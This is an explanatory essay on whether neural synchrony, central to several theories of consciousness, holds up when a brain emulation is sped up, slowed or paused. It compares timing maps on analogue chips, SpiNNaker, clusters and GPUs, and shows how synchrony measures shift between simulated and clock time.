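# Simulated time and clock time: does neural synchrony survive when a brain emulation is sped up, slowed or paused?

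## Brain emulations, two clocks and the theories that rest on synchrony

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity in enough detail to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would map the brain's neurons and their connections, write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and have a computer calculate the whole network's activity from moment to moment. No one has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation could run faster or slower than a living brain. It might complete a day of mental life in a minute and a half, or take more than a year to complete an hour, and its operator could pause and restart it.

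Several theories of consciousness give a central place to neurons that fire in synchrony, within a few milliseconds of each other. Anyone who holds such a theory has to decide what synchrony means for an emulation, because neurons that fire together in simulated time may fire minutes or months apart in clock time.

Calling a model an emulation claims more than calling it a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes the two, following a framework that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in 2008, and illustrates the difference with a diary. A model built from someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but a diary holds far less information than one would need to determine the internal state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the diary model would most likely invent something plausible, while an emulation would reach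 the memory trace itself or report that it has none. The report introduces the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model with the minimum set of properties needed to count as a brain emulation, and reserves "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. The distinction between emulation and simulation also matters for timing, because an emulation has internal events that correspond to the brain's own, and one can ask when each of them happens.

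### Simulated time and clock time

A digital emulation advances in steps. At each step, the program uses the model's equations to calculate every neuron's state a short interval later (0.1 milliseconds, say) and stores the result. Simulated time is the sum of these intervals, and the timing of the model's spikes, delays and rhythms is measured in it. Clock time, also called wall-clock time, is physical time in the room where the computer stands. It does not appear in the equations, so the computer can take a microsecond or a minute to calculate a 0.1 ms step and get the same result.

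The speed factor, k, relates the two clocks:

k = simulated seconds completed ÷ seconds of clock time elapsed

At a constant speed k, a simulated interval of length T takes T/k of clock time. The emulation runs in real time at k = 1, while a simulated second takes a millisecond at k = 1000 and 50 seconds at k = 1/50.

In a thought experiment from the forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a computer represents a mind and its surroundings as one large grid of numbers, which it updates 10,000 times per second of clock time. If each update stands for 0.1 ms of brain activity, k is 1. If the biology turns out to need steps of one microsecond, the same update rate gives k = 1/100. Because k is only an average, two machines with the same k can update the same neuron at different times within a step. The run's timing map is the full rule that gives a clock time for every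 simulated event.

The post's author, who claims no background in philosophy of mind, holds that running a simulated mind slowly makes no difference from its perspective, since its whole environment slows down with it. That seems to settle the matter for a functionalist, who thinks that consciousness requires only the right kind of information processing. An algorithm in the usual sense is a set of transitions between states, with no duration attached to any of them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fourteen kinds of objection to digital consciousness, lists physical time as one of them. It also argues that someone who thinks timing, parallelism or synchronicity might matter breaks with the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not with its spirit, because a richer notion of computation could include such constraints.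 So someone can believe that computers could be conscious and also that timing might matter.

### Spikes, rhythms and synchrony

Neurons signal to one another mainly by spikes, which are electrical pulses about a millisecond long that travel down a neuron's output fibre to the many other neurons it connects with. A neuron fires when it produces a spike.

Large groups of neurons often fire in waves, with many spikes, then few, then many again, at a fairly regular rate. This rhythm is called an oscillation. An electrode in the tissue records it as a rise and fall in voltage, and electrodes on the scalp record a blurred version, the electroencephalogram (EEG). An oscillation's frequency, in hertz (Hz), is the number of cycles per second, so at 40 Hz each cycle lasts 25 ms.

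Neuroscientists divide brain rhythms into frequency bands with Greek names. The fast gamma band, which figures in most of what follows, runs from roughly 30 to 80 Hz, though different authors draw its edges in different places. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, use "40 Hz oscillations" as a label for anything between 35 and 75 Hz. A region can have a gamma rhythm without every neuron taking part. Crick and Koch note that in the visual cortex only a proportion of the active neurons do.

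Separate neurons or brain regions are in synchrony when they fire at the same moment, or at a constant phase (position within the cycle) of a shared rhythm. If two regions both oscillate at 40 Hz and one always peaks 2 ms after the other, it trails by the same 8% of a cycle, or about 29 degrees, each time. Neuroscientists call this phase-locking, and it counts as synchrony even though the two regions never peak together. If the lag varied from cycle to cycle, the regions would not be in synchrony.

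Much of the early interest came from recordings in the visual cortex of cats. Crick and Koch describe an experiment in which two neurons about 7 mm apart both oscillated at about 50 Hz while the animal viewed moving bars. Their oscillations were more closely correlated when the neurons responded to a single bar moving across the scene than when two shorter bars moved separately. Most of the cats in these studies were under light anaesthesia, so their state of awareness is unknown, but researchers have seen similar oscillations in alert cats.

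### Four theories and their units of time

Crick and Koch started from the binding problem. The visual system processes an object's features in different places. In the macaque monkey, neurons in area MT respond mostly to motion and depth, and neurons in area V4 to colour and shape. Crick and Koch knew of no single area whose neurons corresponded to everything the animal sees. Yet people see whole objects, including combinations of features that are new to them, so the brain must have some quick, temporary way of marking which active neurons belong together.

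Their proposed mark is synchronous firing. Attention selects one object, perhaps using a map of conspicuous locations somewhere in the thalamus, a deep brain structure connected to most of the cortex. The neurons that respond to the object's features are spread over several areas, and feedback then starts or aligns 40 Hz oscillations in them. The brain places the bound object in working memory, which holds a handful of items for a few seconds, and the person is aware of it. Crick and Koch argue that this rhythm should have more effect than the same amount of random firing, because spikes that reach a neuron simultaneously affect it more strongly and because a 40 Hz rhythm may set off resonances at the same frequency elsewhere.

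The times in this account are a cycle of about 25 ms, some 60 ms for attention to move from one place to the next, and perhaps 50 to 250 ms for something simple to become conscious. Crick and Koch regard correlated firing as the main theoretical requirement and oscillation as the easiest way for a brain to achieve it. They also suggest, very tentatively, that there is a richer and briefer "fleeting awareness" that occurs without this kind of temporary binding. An emulation that lacked the synchrony would therefore fail their condition for one form of visual awareness, but that would not show that it had no experience at all.

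Revonsuo and Newman (1999), in *Binding and Consciousness*, credit Crick and Koch with first explicitly connecting binding to a theory of consciousness. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) trace the older idea that synchronised spikes do the binding to Christoph von der Malsburg, whose ideas Eckhorn and colleagues and Wolf Singer's group extended into the "temporal binding hypothesis". Engel and Singer (2001), in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness*, state the hypothesis's claim about consciousness, that synchrony with a precision in the millisecond range may be crucial for conscious processing. They say it may play a part in arousal, perceptual integration, attentional selection and working memory, and report that fast gamma oscillations accompany all of these.

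The precision here is milliseconds, a small fraction of a gamma cycle and much finer than Crick and Koch's time unit. Engel and colleagues (1999) write in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. If so, an emulation run without synchrony could not be aware, but finding synchrony would not be enough to show that a run is aware.

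Tononi and Edelman (1998), in *Consciousness and Complexity*, consider a longer timescale. They hold that a group of neurons contributes directly to consciousness only while it belongs to what they call the dynamic core, a large, shifting cluster, mostly in the thalamus and cortex, whose members interact far more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Rapid two-way signalling between regions, which they call reentry, holds the cluster together and must integrate it within a few hundred milliseconds. Synchronous firing tends to result from this signalling and so is a sign of it. But the core must also be able to take on a very large number of different states. Tononi and Edelman point to generalised epileptic seizures, in which huge numbers of neurons fire in lockstep and the patient loses consciousness. On their theory, an emulation run with more synchrony is therefore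 not necessarily a better candidate for consciousness.

The biologist Francisco Varela tied synchrony to the experience of time. In *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*, Varela and Thompson define synchrony as precise phase-locking between widely distributed brain regions, at frequencies from 6 to 80 Hz, lasting a fraction of a second. They emphasise the integration of a whole mental act, with its memories, emotional tone and plans for movement, more than the binding of visual features. Their main human evidence is an experiment that Varela's group published in 1999. Subjects looked at high-contrast black-and-white pictures that most people recognise as faces when upright but usually see as meaningless shapes when upside down. When subjects saw a face, distant regions became phase-locked in the gamma band between 200 and 260 ms after the picture appeared. The locking then collapsed, reaching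 its lowest point at around 500 ms, and a second period of synchrony occurred at about 700 ms, when subjects pressed a button. Gamma activity was similarly strong whether or not people saw a face, but the phase relations differed. Varela and Thompson suggest that the collapse breaks up one assembly of neurons so that the next can form, and so divides experience into moments.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, Varela thought that periods of synchrony lasting around one second were the neural correlate of present-time consciousness. He took the idea of a felt present from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who held that the present moment of experience includes what has just happened and what is about to happen. The philosopher Rick Grush objects that Varela infers the timing of experiences too quickly from the timing of the neural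 processes that support them. This objection matters for emulations because their physical processes can have almost any timing.

Vargas, Canales-Johnson and Fuentes (2013) make the related complaint, in *Neurofenomenología del tiempo según Francisco Varela*, that the time in Varela's neural account is essentially measured clock time, not the lived time of consciousness. A living brain has only one measured time, so a theorist can write "25 ms" or "one second" without specifying a clock. An emulation has two, simulated time and clock time, so each theory needs its own argument about whether its milliseconds are essential or merely describe how fast brains happen to run.

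Researchers also disagree about whether synchrony is a mark of consciousness. Varela and Thompson concede that the evidence in humans is "only correlative", with no direct proof that a change in synchrony changes behaviour or consciousness. Every conclusion about emulations that follows therefore depends on the theory behind it.

### Five runs of one emulation

In the running example, an emulated person looks at a face in simulated surroundings, with no input from the outside world. Two regions of the emulated brain, X and Y, share a 40 Hz rhythm, and Y fires 2 ms after X in every cycle, with both figures in simulated time. The same activity takes place in five runs, and by stipulation each spike occurs at the same simulated time in every run.

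| Run | Machine | k | Clock time for one simulated second | Clock time for one 25 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any machine that keeps real time | 1 | 1 second | 25 ms |
| B | Analogue chip | 1000 | 1 ms | 25 microseconds |
| C | Parallel cluster | 1/50 | 50 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| D | One serial processor | 1/10,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes | 4 minutes 10 seconds |
| E | The cluster of run C, stopped for a year | 1/50 while running | 50 seconds, plus the year if the stop falls within it | 1.25 seconds, plus a year for the interrupted cycle |

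In run B, voltages in the analogue chip's circuits represent the voltages of neurons and change continuously rather than in steps, following the same equations a thousand times faster. In run C, many processors work at the same time, each computing a share of the neurons, and pass spikes to one another as they go. In run D, a single processor computes all the neurons in turn before moving on to the next step.

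Run E is run C with one interruption. The operator halts the cluster in the middle of a cycle, after X has fired but before Y has, and the model's complete state is kept in storage. A year later the operator restarts the cluster from that state. It computes the next step, which has the same simulated time it would have had without the pause, and Y fires within 2 ms of simulated time.

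## Finding out when the machine computes each simulated event

To tell whether regions X and Y fire together on the clock as well as in simulated time, an assessor needs the run's timing map. Written as a function, the map takes a neuron i and a simulated time t and returns M(i, t), the clock time at which the machine computes that neuron's state at t. In the simplest case

M(i, t) = M₀ + t/k

where M₀ is the clock time at which the run started. The neuron's number does not appear on the right-hand side, so neurons that fire together in simulated time also fire together on the clock. On most machines the clock time does depend on the neuron, and sometimes on what other work the machine was doing.

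A digital spike has more than one clock time. A processor detects that a neuron's voltage has crossed the firing threshold and later sends a message about it. After a further delay, another processor adds the message's effect to the receiving neuron. Below, a spike's clock time means the moment when the first processor detects the crossing.

### Analogue chips and SpiNNaker

Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS machine has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. The voltage across a neuron's membrane decays with a time constant equal to the membrane's capacitance divided by its leak conductance, often around 10 ms. The chip's circuits follow the same equation but have a far smaller ratio of capacitance to conductance, so their voltages trace the same curve in much less time. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives the speed of the wafer-sized version as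 k = 10,000. At that speed, a 10 ms time constant becomes one microsecond, and a cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm lasts 2.5 microseconds.

All the circuits run at once, and they have no separate variable for simulated time. Experimenters calculate simulated time by multiplying the clock reading by k. The timing map is therefore uniform scaling, so any two spikes come in the same order in simulated time as in clock time.

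This holds only if every delay shrinks by the same factor, including the time spikes spend travelling between circuits. If a message took, say, 100 nanoseconds, it would add 1 ms of simulated delay at k = 10,000, which is half of Y's lag behind X. The designers have to count that time as part of the model's delays. This is harder for larger models because they spread over more chips. The newer BrainScaleS-2 provides 256 synapses (connections) per neuron circuit, while neurons in a standard model of the cortex have 3,880 on average. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that this model would need more than 2,000 of the chips.

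SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is also neuromorphic (its design borrows from the nervous system), but it is digital. It has many small processor cores, 18 to a chip, and each core simulates its own group of neurons. Its designers intended it to compute each 1 ms step of simulated time in 1 ms of clock time. Within a step, a core computes its neurons one after another, so simulated time matches clock time from step to step but not for each neuron.

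Végh and Berki (2020), in *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems*, reserve "real time" for systems in which every computing event happens on the biologically correct time scale. Most engineers use it for systems that keep up on average. If a theory requires physical precision of 2 ms, an emulation must come close to meeting the stricter definition, and a manufacturer's specification of k = 1 does not guarantee that it will.

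### Clusters that compute in steps

Most large simulations run on clusters, in which many computers, or nodes, each hold a share of the neurons. In NEST, a widely used simulator, the model's shortest synaptic delay limits how far a node can advance before it receives data from the others. If that delay is 1 ms, no neuron can affect another for at least 1 ms of simulated time, so each node can safely advance its neurons by that much on its own. If nodes advanced at their own pace for longer, some would have to handle what Végh (2020), in *How Deep the Machine Learning Can Be*, calls "signals from the future".

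Schöfmann and colleagues divide each cycle of such a program into four phases:

1. Update: each node advances its neurons through the interval and records which of them fire.
2. Collocate: it packs the spikes into buffers.
3. Communicate: the nodes exchange buffers.
4. Deliver: each node adds the spikes' effects to its neurons' input buffers, in the slot for the simulated time at which each spike is due.

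All the nodes take part in the exchange, so fast ones have to wait for slow ones. A plot of simulated time against clock time looks like a staircase, because simulated time stays at one value while the processors work through a cycle, then jumps by the length of the interval.

Within a cycle, a processor usually computes its neurons in an order that depends on where they are in memory. When the interval contains several steps, the program may take one neuron through all of them before it starts on the next. Suppose the interval is 1 ms, the steps are 0.1 ms, and neuron A spikes at 0.9 ms and neuron B at 0.1 ms. The program could compute A's spike first, reversing their simulated order. The result is still correct, since B's spike cannot reach A before the interval ends.

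Messages can also travel out of order. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole-brain simulator that first sends the spikes that must leave in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send spikes due in later steps. Delays in the model average about 76 steps and reach 354. A message that arrives early is held at its destination and takes effect in the correct step, so someone who watched only the network traffic would get the wrong timing map.

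### Event queues, shared processors and restarts

Instead of advancing in fixed steps, an event-driven simulator keeps a list of coming events sorted by simulated time. It takes the earliest event, updates only the neurons that event affects, adds any resulting spikes to the list and jumps to the next event. Simulated time advances unevenly relative to clock time, because clock time depends on the number of events. A silent 100 ms may take almost no time to compute, while a gamma peak at which thousands of neurons fire within a millisecond may take longer than the rest of the cycle, so the simulation runs slowest when the simulated firing is most synchronous. Some parallel versions let processors compute ahead on a guess and undo the work if a late message contradicts it, so a raw log can contain spikes that are not part of the final simulated history.

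Simulators with fixed steps also slow down when neurons fire more. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites a simulation of cat visual cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons, that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate. That is about 1,300 times slower at 2 Hz and 3,200 times slower at 5 Hz.

Graphics processors (GPUs) often switch between several jobs. Suppose that an emulation computes at k = 5 but has the GPU for 2 ms in every 10. Its average speed is k = 1. A 25 ms cycle needs 5 ms of computing, which takes either 21 or 29 ms of clock time, depending on where in a 2 ms turn the cycle begins. Y's spike usually comes 0.4 ms of clock time after X's, but one time in five the GPU switches to another job between them, and the gap is 8.4 ms. An operator who reported only the average speed could truthfully call this a real-time run.

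Longer gaps come from checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything the program needs to continue. Operators use them when a job reaches its time limit or a machine needs repair. The copy must include spikes that have not yet arrived. In Schöfmann and colleagues' program, each neuron's input buffer covers 60 steps of 0.1 ms, so a spike can wait there for up to 6 ms of simulated time. When the operator halts run E, X's spike may be in such a buffer. If the checkpoint saved the voltages but not the buffers, the spike would be lost and Y might not fire after the restart. How such a stop affects the emulated person's experience depends on one's theory of consciousness.

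Together these machines produce four timing maps.

| Timing map | What happens on the clock | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling | Every interval shrinks or stretches by the same factor | Analogue chips | Run B |
| Scaling with gaps | Simulated time advances, stops while the machine does something else, and resumes | Shared GPUs, checkpoints | Run E |
| Staircase of steps | Simulated time stays still during a cycle of computation, then jumps | SpiNNaker, clusters, GPUs | Run C |
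| Order scrambled within a step | A processor computes neurons in memory order, whatever their order of firing | Any processor that handles several neurons in turn | Run D |

Real runs often combine these patterns. Run E follows a staircase and has a year-long gap, and each of its processors computes the events within a step out of order.

### Run D, one neuron at a time

Run D's processor has a million neurons to compute and spends one microsecond on each, so a 0.1 ms step takes one second of clock time. If the neurons have numbers i from 0 to 999,999 and the steps have numbers n from 0, the timing map is

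M(i, n) = n × 1 second + i × 1 microsecond

counted from the start of the run, and ignoring the time needed to pass spikes on.

Suppose that neurons 0 and 999,999 both fire in step 500. In simulated time they are synchronous to within the model's resolution. The processor computes the first spike at 500 seconds of clock time and the second at 500.999999 seconds, almost a second later. Now suppose that neuron 999,999 fires in step 500 and neuron 0 in step 501. These spikes are 0.1 ms apart in simulated time, but the processor computes them one microsecond apart, about a million times closer together on the clock than the spikes in the first example.

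The distortion matters much less over longer intervals. Y fires 2 ms, or 20 steps, after X. If the X neuron is number 200,000 and the Y neuron number 700,000, the lag on the clock is 20.5 seconds instead of 20. This lag is the same in every cycle because the processor always takes the neurons in the same order. If a scheduler shuffled the order at each step, the lag would vary between about 19 and 21 seconds. In both cases each spike comes less than one second later than it would under uniform scaling, and one second is 0.4% of the cycle of 4 minutes 10 seconds. Proportionally, then, the timing in run D is close to that of a uniformly slowed brain. However, no two neurons fire at the same clock time, because the processor works on one neuron at a time, and whether that matters for consciousness is a separate question.

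Run D's design would be too slow for a whole human brain. With 86 billion neurons at a microsecond each, one step would take about 24 hours and one simulated second about 27 years. Researchers use parallel machines, which produce the same scrambling on a smaller scale. Schöfmann and colleagues ran a model of 77,169 neurons on four Graphcore IPUs, processors built for machine learning, with 5,888 cores between them. Each core handled about 13 neurons and updated them in pairs. Each 0.1 ms step took 4.4 microseconds to compute, so spikes from the same step were at most 4.4 microseconds apart in clock time.

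### Published speeds

Researchers usually report the real-time factor, which is clock time divided by simulated time, or 1/k. The two are easy to mix up, but a real-time factor of 20 means the simulation runs 20 times slower than real time, while a k of 20 means it runs 20 times faster.

The standard test is the cortical microcircuit, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It uses simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, lose some of the total over time, and fire when it reaches a threshold. When the model came out in 2014, one simulated second took several minutes to compute. The table shows values of k calculated from results that Senk and colleagues collected, along with Schöfmann and colleagues' result from 2026. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

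| Year | Simulator and hardware | k | Clock time for one 25 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 12 cluster nodes | 0.41 | 62 ms |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 500 ms |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 25 ms |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 cluster nodes | 1.9 | 13 ms |
| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 6.8 ms |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20 | 1.25 ms |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 1.1 ms |

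SpiNNaker used the same type of chip in 2018 and 2019, and improved because its software divided the work differently. BrainScaleS is not in the table because that hardware can fit only a reduced version of the microcircuit.

The next target is k = 100, which is hard to reach because processors have to communicate. At that speed, each 0.1 ms step must finish in one microsecond. According to Senk and colleagues, a message takes about 5 microseconds on an older Infiniband network, a common type of cluster link, and about 0.5 on a modern one. GPUs have a similar problem. GeNN starts four programs on the GPU in every step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, which limits k to around 10. Adding hardware does not necessarily help. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs to eight, k fell to 15.6 at best. A digital emulation at k = 1000 would have to finish each step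 in 0.1 microseconds, so in the near term an emulation that fast would more plausibly be analogue, as run B is. A model whose shortest delay between nodes covered many steps would ease the limit, because its nodes could exchange spikes less often.

Larger models run slower. The most detailed recent example is a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which a team led by Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov presented in November 2025. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the team modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments and that one simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to compute, a speed close to run C's. He added that much smaller simulations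 this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. The model has no plasticity (the brain's ability to change its own connections) and no neuromodulators, and Arkhipov stressed that being able to run a brain model does not make it complete or accurate.

For comparison, an earlier network on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, had 1.86 billion much simpler neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* reports that the network took 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes, to simulate one second.

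The largest run of 2026, by Feng and colleagues, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds for one series of tests but do not say how much simulated time this covered, so nobody can calculate k from these figures. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but it is not an emulation because its connections follow statistical rules derived from brain scans.

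Models of whole small animals need far less hardware. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000, fewer than two microcircuits contain, and it has fewer synapses than a single microcircuit. If the fly's neurons are modeled as simply as the microcircuit's, machines like those in the table should be able to run its brain faster than real time, although simulating a body and surroundings would add computation.

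Published speeds are poor evidence about the timing of any particular spike, so an assessor will have to ask for a log. Schöfmann and colleagues timed their runs with spike output switched off, as is standard in these benchmarks, and recorded spikes only in separate, untimed runs. The speeds also leave out the time needed to build the network, which was more than two minutes in their case.

### What to log

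For each spike, the log should record the neuron, the simulated time, the clock time and the processor that computed it. It should also record when the spike's message arrived and in which step it took effect. For the whole run, it should record when each step began and ended on every node, when the operating system suspended the job, and when the operator saved or loaded a checkpoint. Clock times should come from the hardware. For example, Schöfmann and colleagues counted the IPU's cycles, which last about half a nanosecond each.

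Logging every spike is often impractical because it would slow the run and change the timing that the assessor wants to measure. The microcircuit produces about 247,000 spikes per simulated second, or 5.6 million per second of clock time at k = 22.7. At the same firing rate, a model with 86 billion neurons would produce about 275 billion spikes per simulated second. It is usually enough to log a sample of neurons from X and Y over several hundred cycles, plus the times of all the steps. If the program computes its neurons in a fixed order at a steady rate, as in run D, the assessor can work out the other spike times from the step times.

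The easiest fault to find is a stretch of clock time in which simulated time does not advance. If the suspension and checkpoint records do not account for it, something else stopped the run. If a simulated event appears at two clock times, the machine has usually crashed, resumed from an earlier checkpoint and computed part of the simulated history again.

Lost and late spikes are more serious, because they change the simulated activity itself. The IPU program stores spikes in fixed-size buffers and can lose some if a buffer overflows. Schöfmann and colleagues first ran each configuration with a check that aborts the run on overflow, then switched the check off for the timed runs, which used the same random seeds and durations. That is reasonable for a benchmark that repeats the same activity, but an emulation with unpredictable input could overflow a buffer in a situation the test runs didn't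 cover, so its operator should leave the check on. Late spikes are a risk on machines that must run in real time, because each step has to start on schedule, and a spike that arrives after its step will act late or not at all. A cluster without that constraint can wait when it falls behind, which lowers k but leaves the simulated spikes unchanged.

Some apparent faults come from the log itself. If two nodes' clocks disagree by 10 microseconds, a spike can seem to arrive before its sender fired, so the assessor needs to know how closely the operator synchronised the clocks. Simulated times also have limited precision. With SpiNNaker's original 1 ms steps, spikes up to a millisecond apart get the same time stamp, and Y's lag of 2 ms is only two steps. Synchrony that looks perfect at that resolution means little for a theory that requires precision in the millisecond range.

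The five runs in the running example are stipulated to produce identical spikes, but an assessor should check this before comparing real runs on different machines. Benchmark teams validate a simulator by comparing its average firing rates, correlations and intervals between spikes with reference data. Two simulators can pass that test without producing the same spikes at the same simulated times, and small differences in rounding can be enough to make them diverge. If the logs show that the spikes in a fast run and a slow run differ in simulated time as well as clock time, any difference in synchrony between the runs may have a cause other than the change of speed.

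## Measuring synchrony on each clock

With a log of the run, an assessor can measure the synchrony between X and Y twice, once with the spikes' simulated times and once with their clock times. Neuroscientists commonly use three measures: the phase-locking value, coherence, and a count of spikes that coincide within a window. The choice among them is largely technical for a living brain, but for an emulation it can decide whether X and Y count as synchronous at all, because a change of speed changes the results of some measures but not others.

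### Three measures

The phase-locking value (PLV) is a number from 0 to 1 that says how constant the phase difference between two rhythms is. To calculate it, software first filters both recordings to a narrow band around the frequency of interest. It then applies the Hilbert transform, which makes a copy of each signal shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The signal and its shifted copy give the coordinates of a point that circles the origin once per cycle, and the point's angle is the phase. Nothing in this is specific to neurons, and *Advanced heart disease classification based on multi-channel heart sound coupling features* applies the same steps to heart sounds. If Δφ(tₙ) is the phase difference at the nth of N sample times, then

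PLV = | (1/N) Σ exp(iΔφ(tₙ)) |

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1 whose angle is the phase difference, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow. If Y always trails X by 28.8 degrees, all the arrows point the same way and the PLV is 1. If the difference is 0 degrees half the time and 90 degrees the other half, the PLV is 0.71. If the differences are spread evenly around the circle, the arrows cancel and the PLV is 0.

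Coherence compares two signals one frequency at a time. *Optogenetic modulation of hippocampal oscillations ameliorates spatial cognition and hippocampal dysrhythmia* defines it as

Coh(f) = | ⟨Sxy(f)⟩ | / √( ⟨Sxx(f)⟩ ⟨Syy(f)⟩ )

Here Sxx and Syy are the power of each signal at frequency f, and Sxy, the cross-spectrum, combines their amplitudes with their relative phase. The angle brackets denote an average over many stretches of recording, without which the ratio would be 1 for any two signals. Coherence, like the PLV, runs from 0 to 1, but stretches with larger oscillations affect it more. The PLV does not depend on amplitude, so *Dynamic signatures of the Eureka effect*, an EEG study, reports it alongside coherence.

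A coincidence count uses the spikes directly. The assessor chooses a window w and calculates

C(w) = X spikes with a Y spike at most w before or after ÷ all X spikes

Some coincidences happen by chance. If Y fired at random at an average rate r, the expected value of C(w) would be 1 − exp(−2wr), which is 4.9% for r = 5 Hz and w = 5 ms. Only a value well above this is evidence of synchrony.

### Uniform changes of speed

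If the timing map is uniform scaling, a signal with the value x(t) at simulated time t has the value x(kτ) at clock time τ, counted from the start of the run. Its phase at clock time τ is therefore its phase at simulated time kτ. This is true of both X and Y, so their phase difference at corresponding times is the same on both clocks, and so is the PLV.

Speeding a signal up by k moves every component from frequency f to kf. It also multiplies the top and bottom of the coherence formula by the same factor, which cancels:

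Coh_clock(kf) = Coh_sim(f)

Intervals between spikes shrink by the factor k, so a coincidence count keeps its value only if the window shrinks too:

C_clock(w/k) = C_sim(w)

| Quantity | Simulated time | Run B, clock time | Run C, clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the rhythm | 25 ms | 25 microseconds | 1.25 s |
| Y's lag behind X | 2 ms | 2 microseconds | 100 ms |
| Phase lag | 28.8° | 28.8° | 28.8° |
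| Phase-locking value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency of the coherence peak | 40 Hz | 40,000 Hz | 0.8 Hz |
| Window equal to 5 ms of simulated time | 5 ms | 5 microseconds | 250 ms |
| Length of a 5 ms window on this clock | a fifth of a cycle | 200 cycles | 0.4% of a cycle |

Run C's cluster computes in steps, although the figures for that run treat it as a uniformly slowed brain. If each step covers 0.1 ms of simulated time, it takes 5 ms of clock time. This can shift Y's lag by up to 5 ms in either direction, or 1.4 degrees of phase.

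The last row of the table shows what goes wrong when the window is fixed in clock time. In simulated time, a 5 ms window accepts every pair of spikes from X and Y. In run B, 5 ms of clock time spans 200 cycles, so every spike has a partner, even when the two neurons are unrelated. A neuron that fires at 5 Hz in simulated time fires 5,000 times per second of clock time in this run, which raises the chance level from 4.9% to practically 100%. In run C, the same window covers only 0.1 ms of simulated time. The lag between X and Y is 100 ms of clock time, far outside the window, so the count is zero. An assessor who used this window would report universal synchrony in run B and none in run C, although the simulated activity is identical.

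Researchers also fix the PLV's settings in physical units. *Hippocampal‐Prelimbic Coupling During Context‐Dependent Extinction Retrieval in Rats* filters its recordings to 6–8 Hz and calculates phase differences in a sliding window of 250 ms. To apply the same analysis to run B's clock times, an assessor would need a filter of 6,000–8,000 Hz and a window of 250 microseconds. The original filter would pick out fluctuations that each take more than two minutes of simulated time in run B, and simulated frequencies of 300–400 Hz in run C.

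Recording equipment has built-in limits too. In *Endotoxemia-induced inflammation and the effect on the human brain*, a study of fever described below, van den Boogaard, Ramakers and colleagues (2010) recorded EEG at 256 samples per second and filtered out everything below 1 Hz or above 70 Hz. These settings are sensible for a person but would miss the shared rhythm in both runs, because 40,000 Hz is far above that range and 0.8 Hz is slightly below it.

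The length of the recording matters because a PLV from few cycles is high by chance. Ten seconds of clock time contain 400,000 cycles of run B but only eight of run C. If each cycle contributes one independent phase difference, two unrelated rhythms give an average PLV of about 0.89/√N, where N is the number of cycles. That is 0.001 for run B and 0.3 for run C. To lower the chance level in run C to 0.05, the assessor would need about 320 cycles, or 400 seconds of recording. The simplest way to avoid all these errors is to state every setting in cycles and convert it to seconds separately for each run.

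### Pauses and uneven speed

Run E stands still for a year, about 31.5 million seconds. An assessor might calculate its PLV over one simulated second that includes the stop, taking samples at regular intervals of clock time and using the last computed phase whenever nothing changes. The samples then come from 50 seconds of running and a year in which the phase difference is frozen. If p is the fraction of clock time for which the machine was stopped, the result is

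PLV_clock = | (1 − p)z + p exp(iθ) |

where z is the average arrow while the machine was running and θ is the frozen phase difference. Here p is 0.999998, so the PLV comes out above 0.99999 whatever z is. Two regions with no synchrony at all would get a nearly perfect score. If the software instead calculated phase from the clock-time trace, the result would be no better, because a flat line has no phase. The filter's output would fall to zero during the stop, and the Hilbert transform would return the angle of rounding errors.

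The same stop barely affects a coincidence count. The simulated second contains 40 pairs of spikes from X and Y. With the window scaled to 250 ms, 39 pairs fall within it, and only the pair that the stop separated falls outside. The average lag in clock time is about nine days, but the median is 100 ms, so a report on a run with pauses should give the median.

Short, regular pauses cause a different problem. The shared GPU from the previous section computes at k = 5 for 2 ms in every 10 ms, so it averages k = 1. A smooth 40 Hz wave in simulated time becomes, in clock time, short pieces of a 200 Hz wave separated by flat stretches. About 70% of its power stays at 40 Hz. Another 17% appears at 60 Hz, which is also in the gamma band, and most of the rest at 140 Hz. An assessor who filtered the clock-time signals around 60 Hz would find a second gamma rhythm that the emulated brain doesn't have,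 with a PLV of 1 and with Y coming before X instead of after it.

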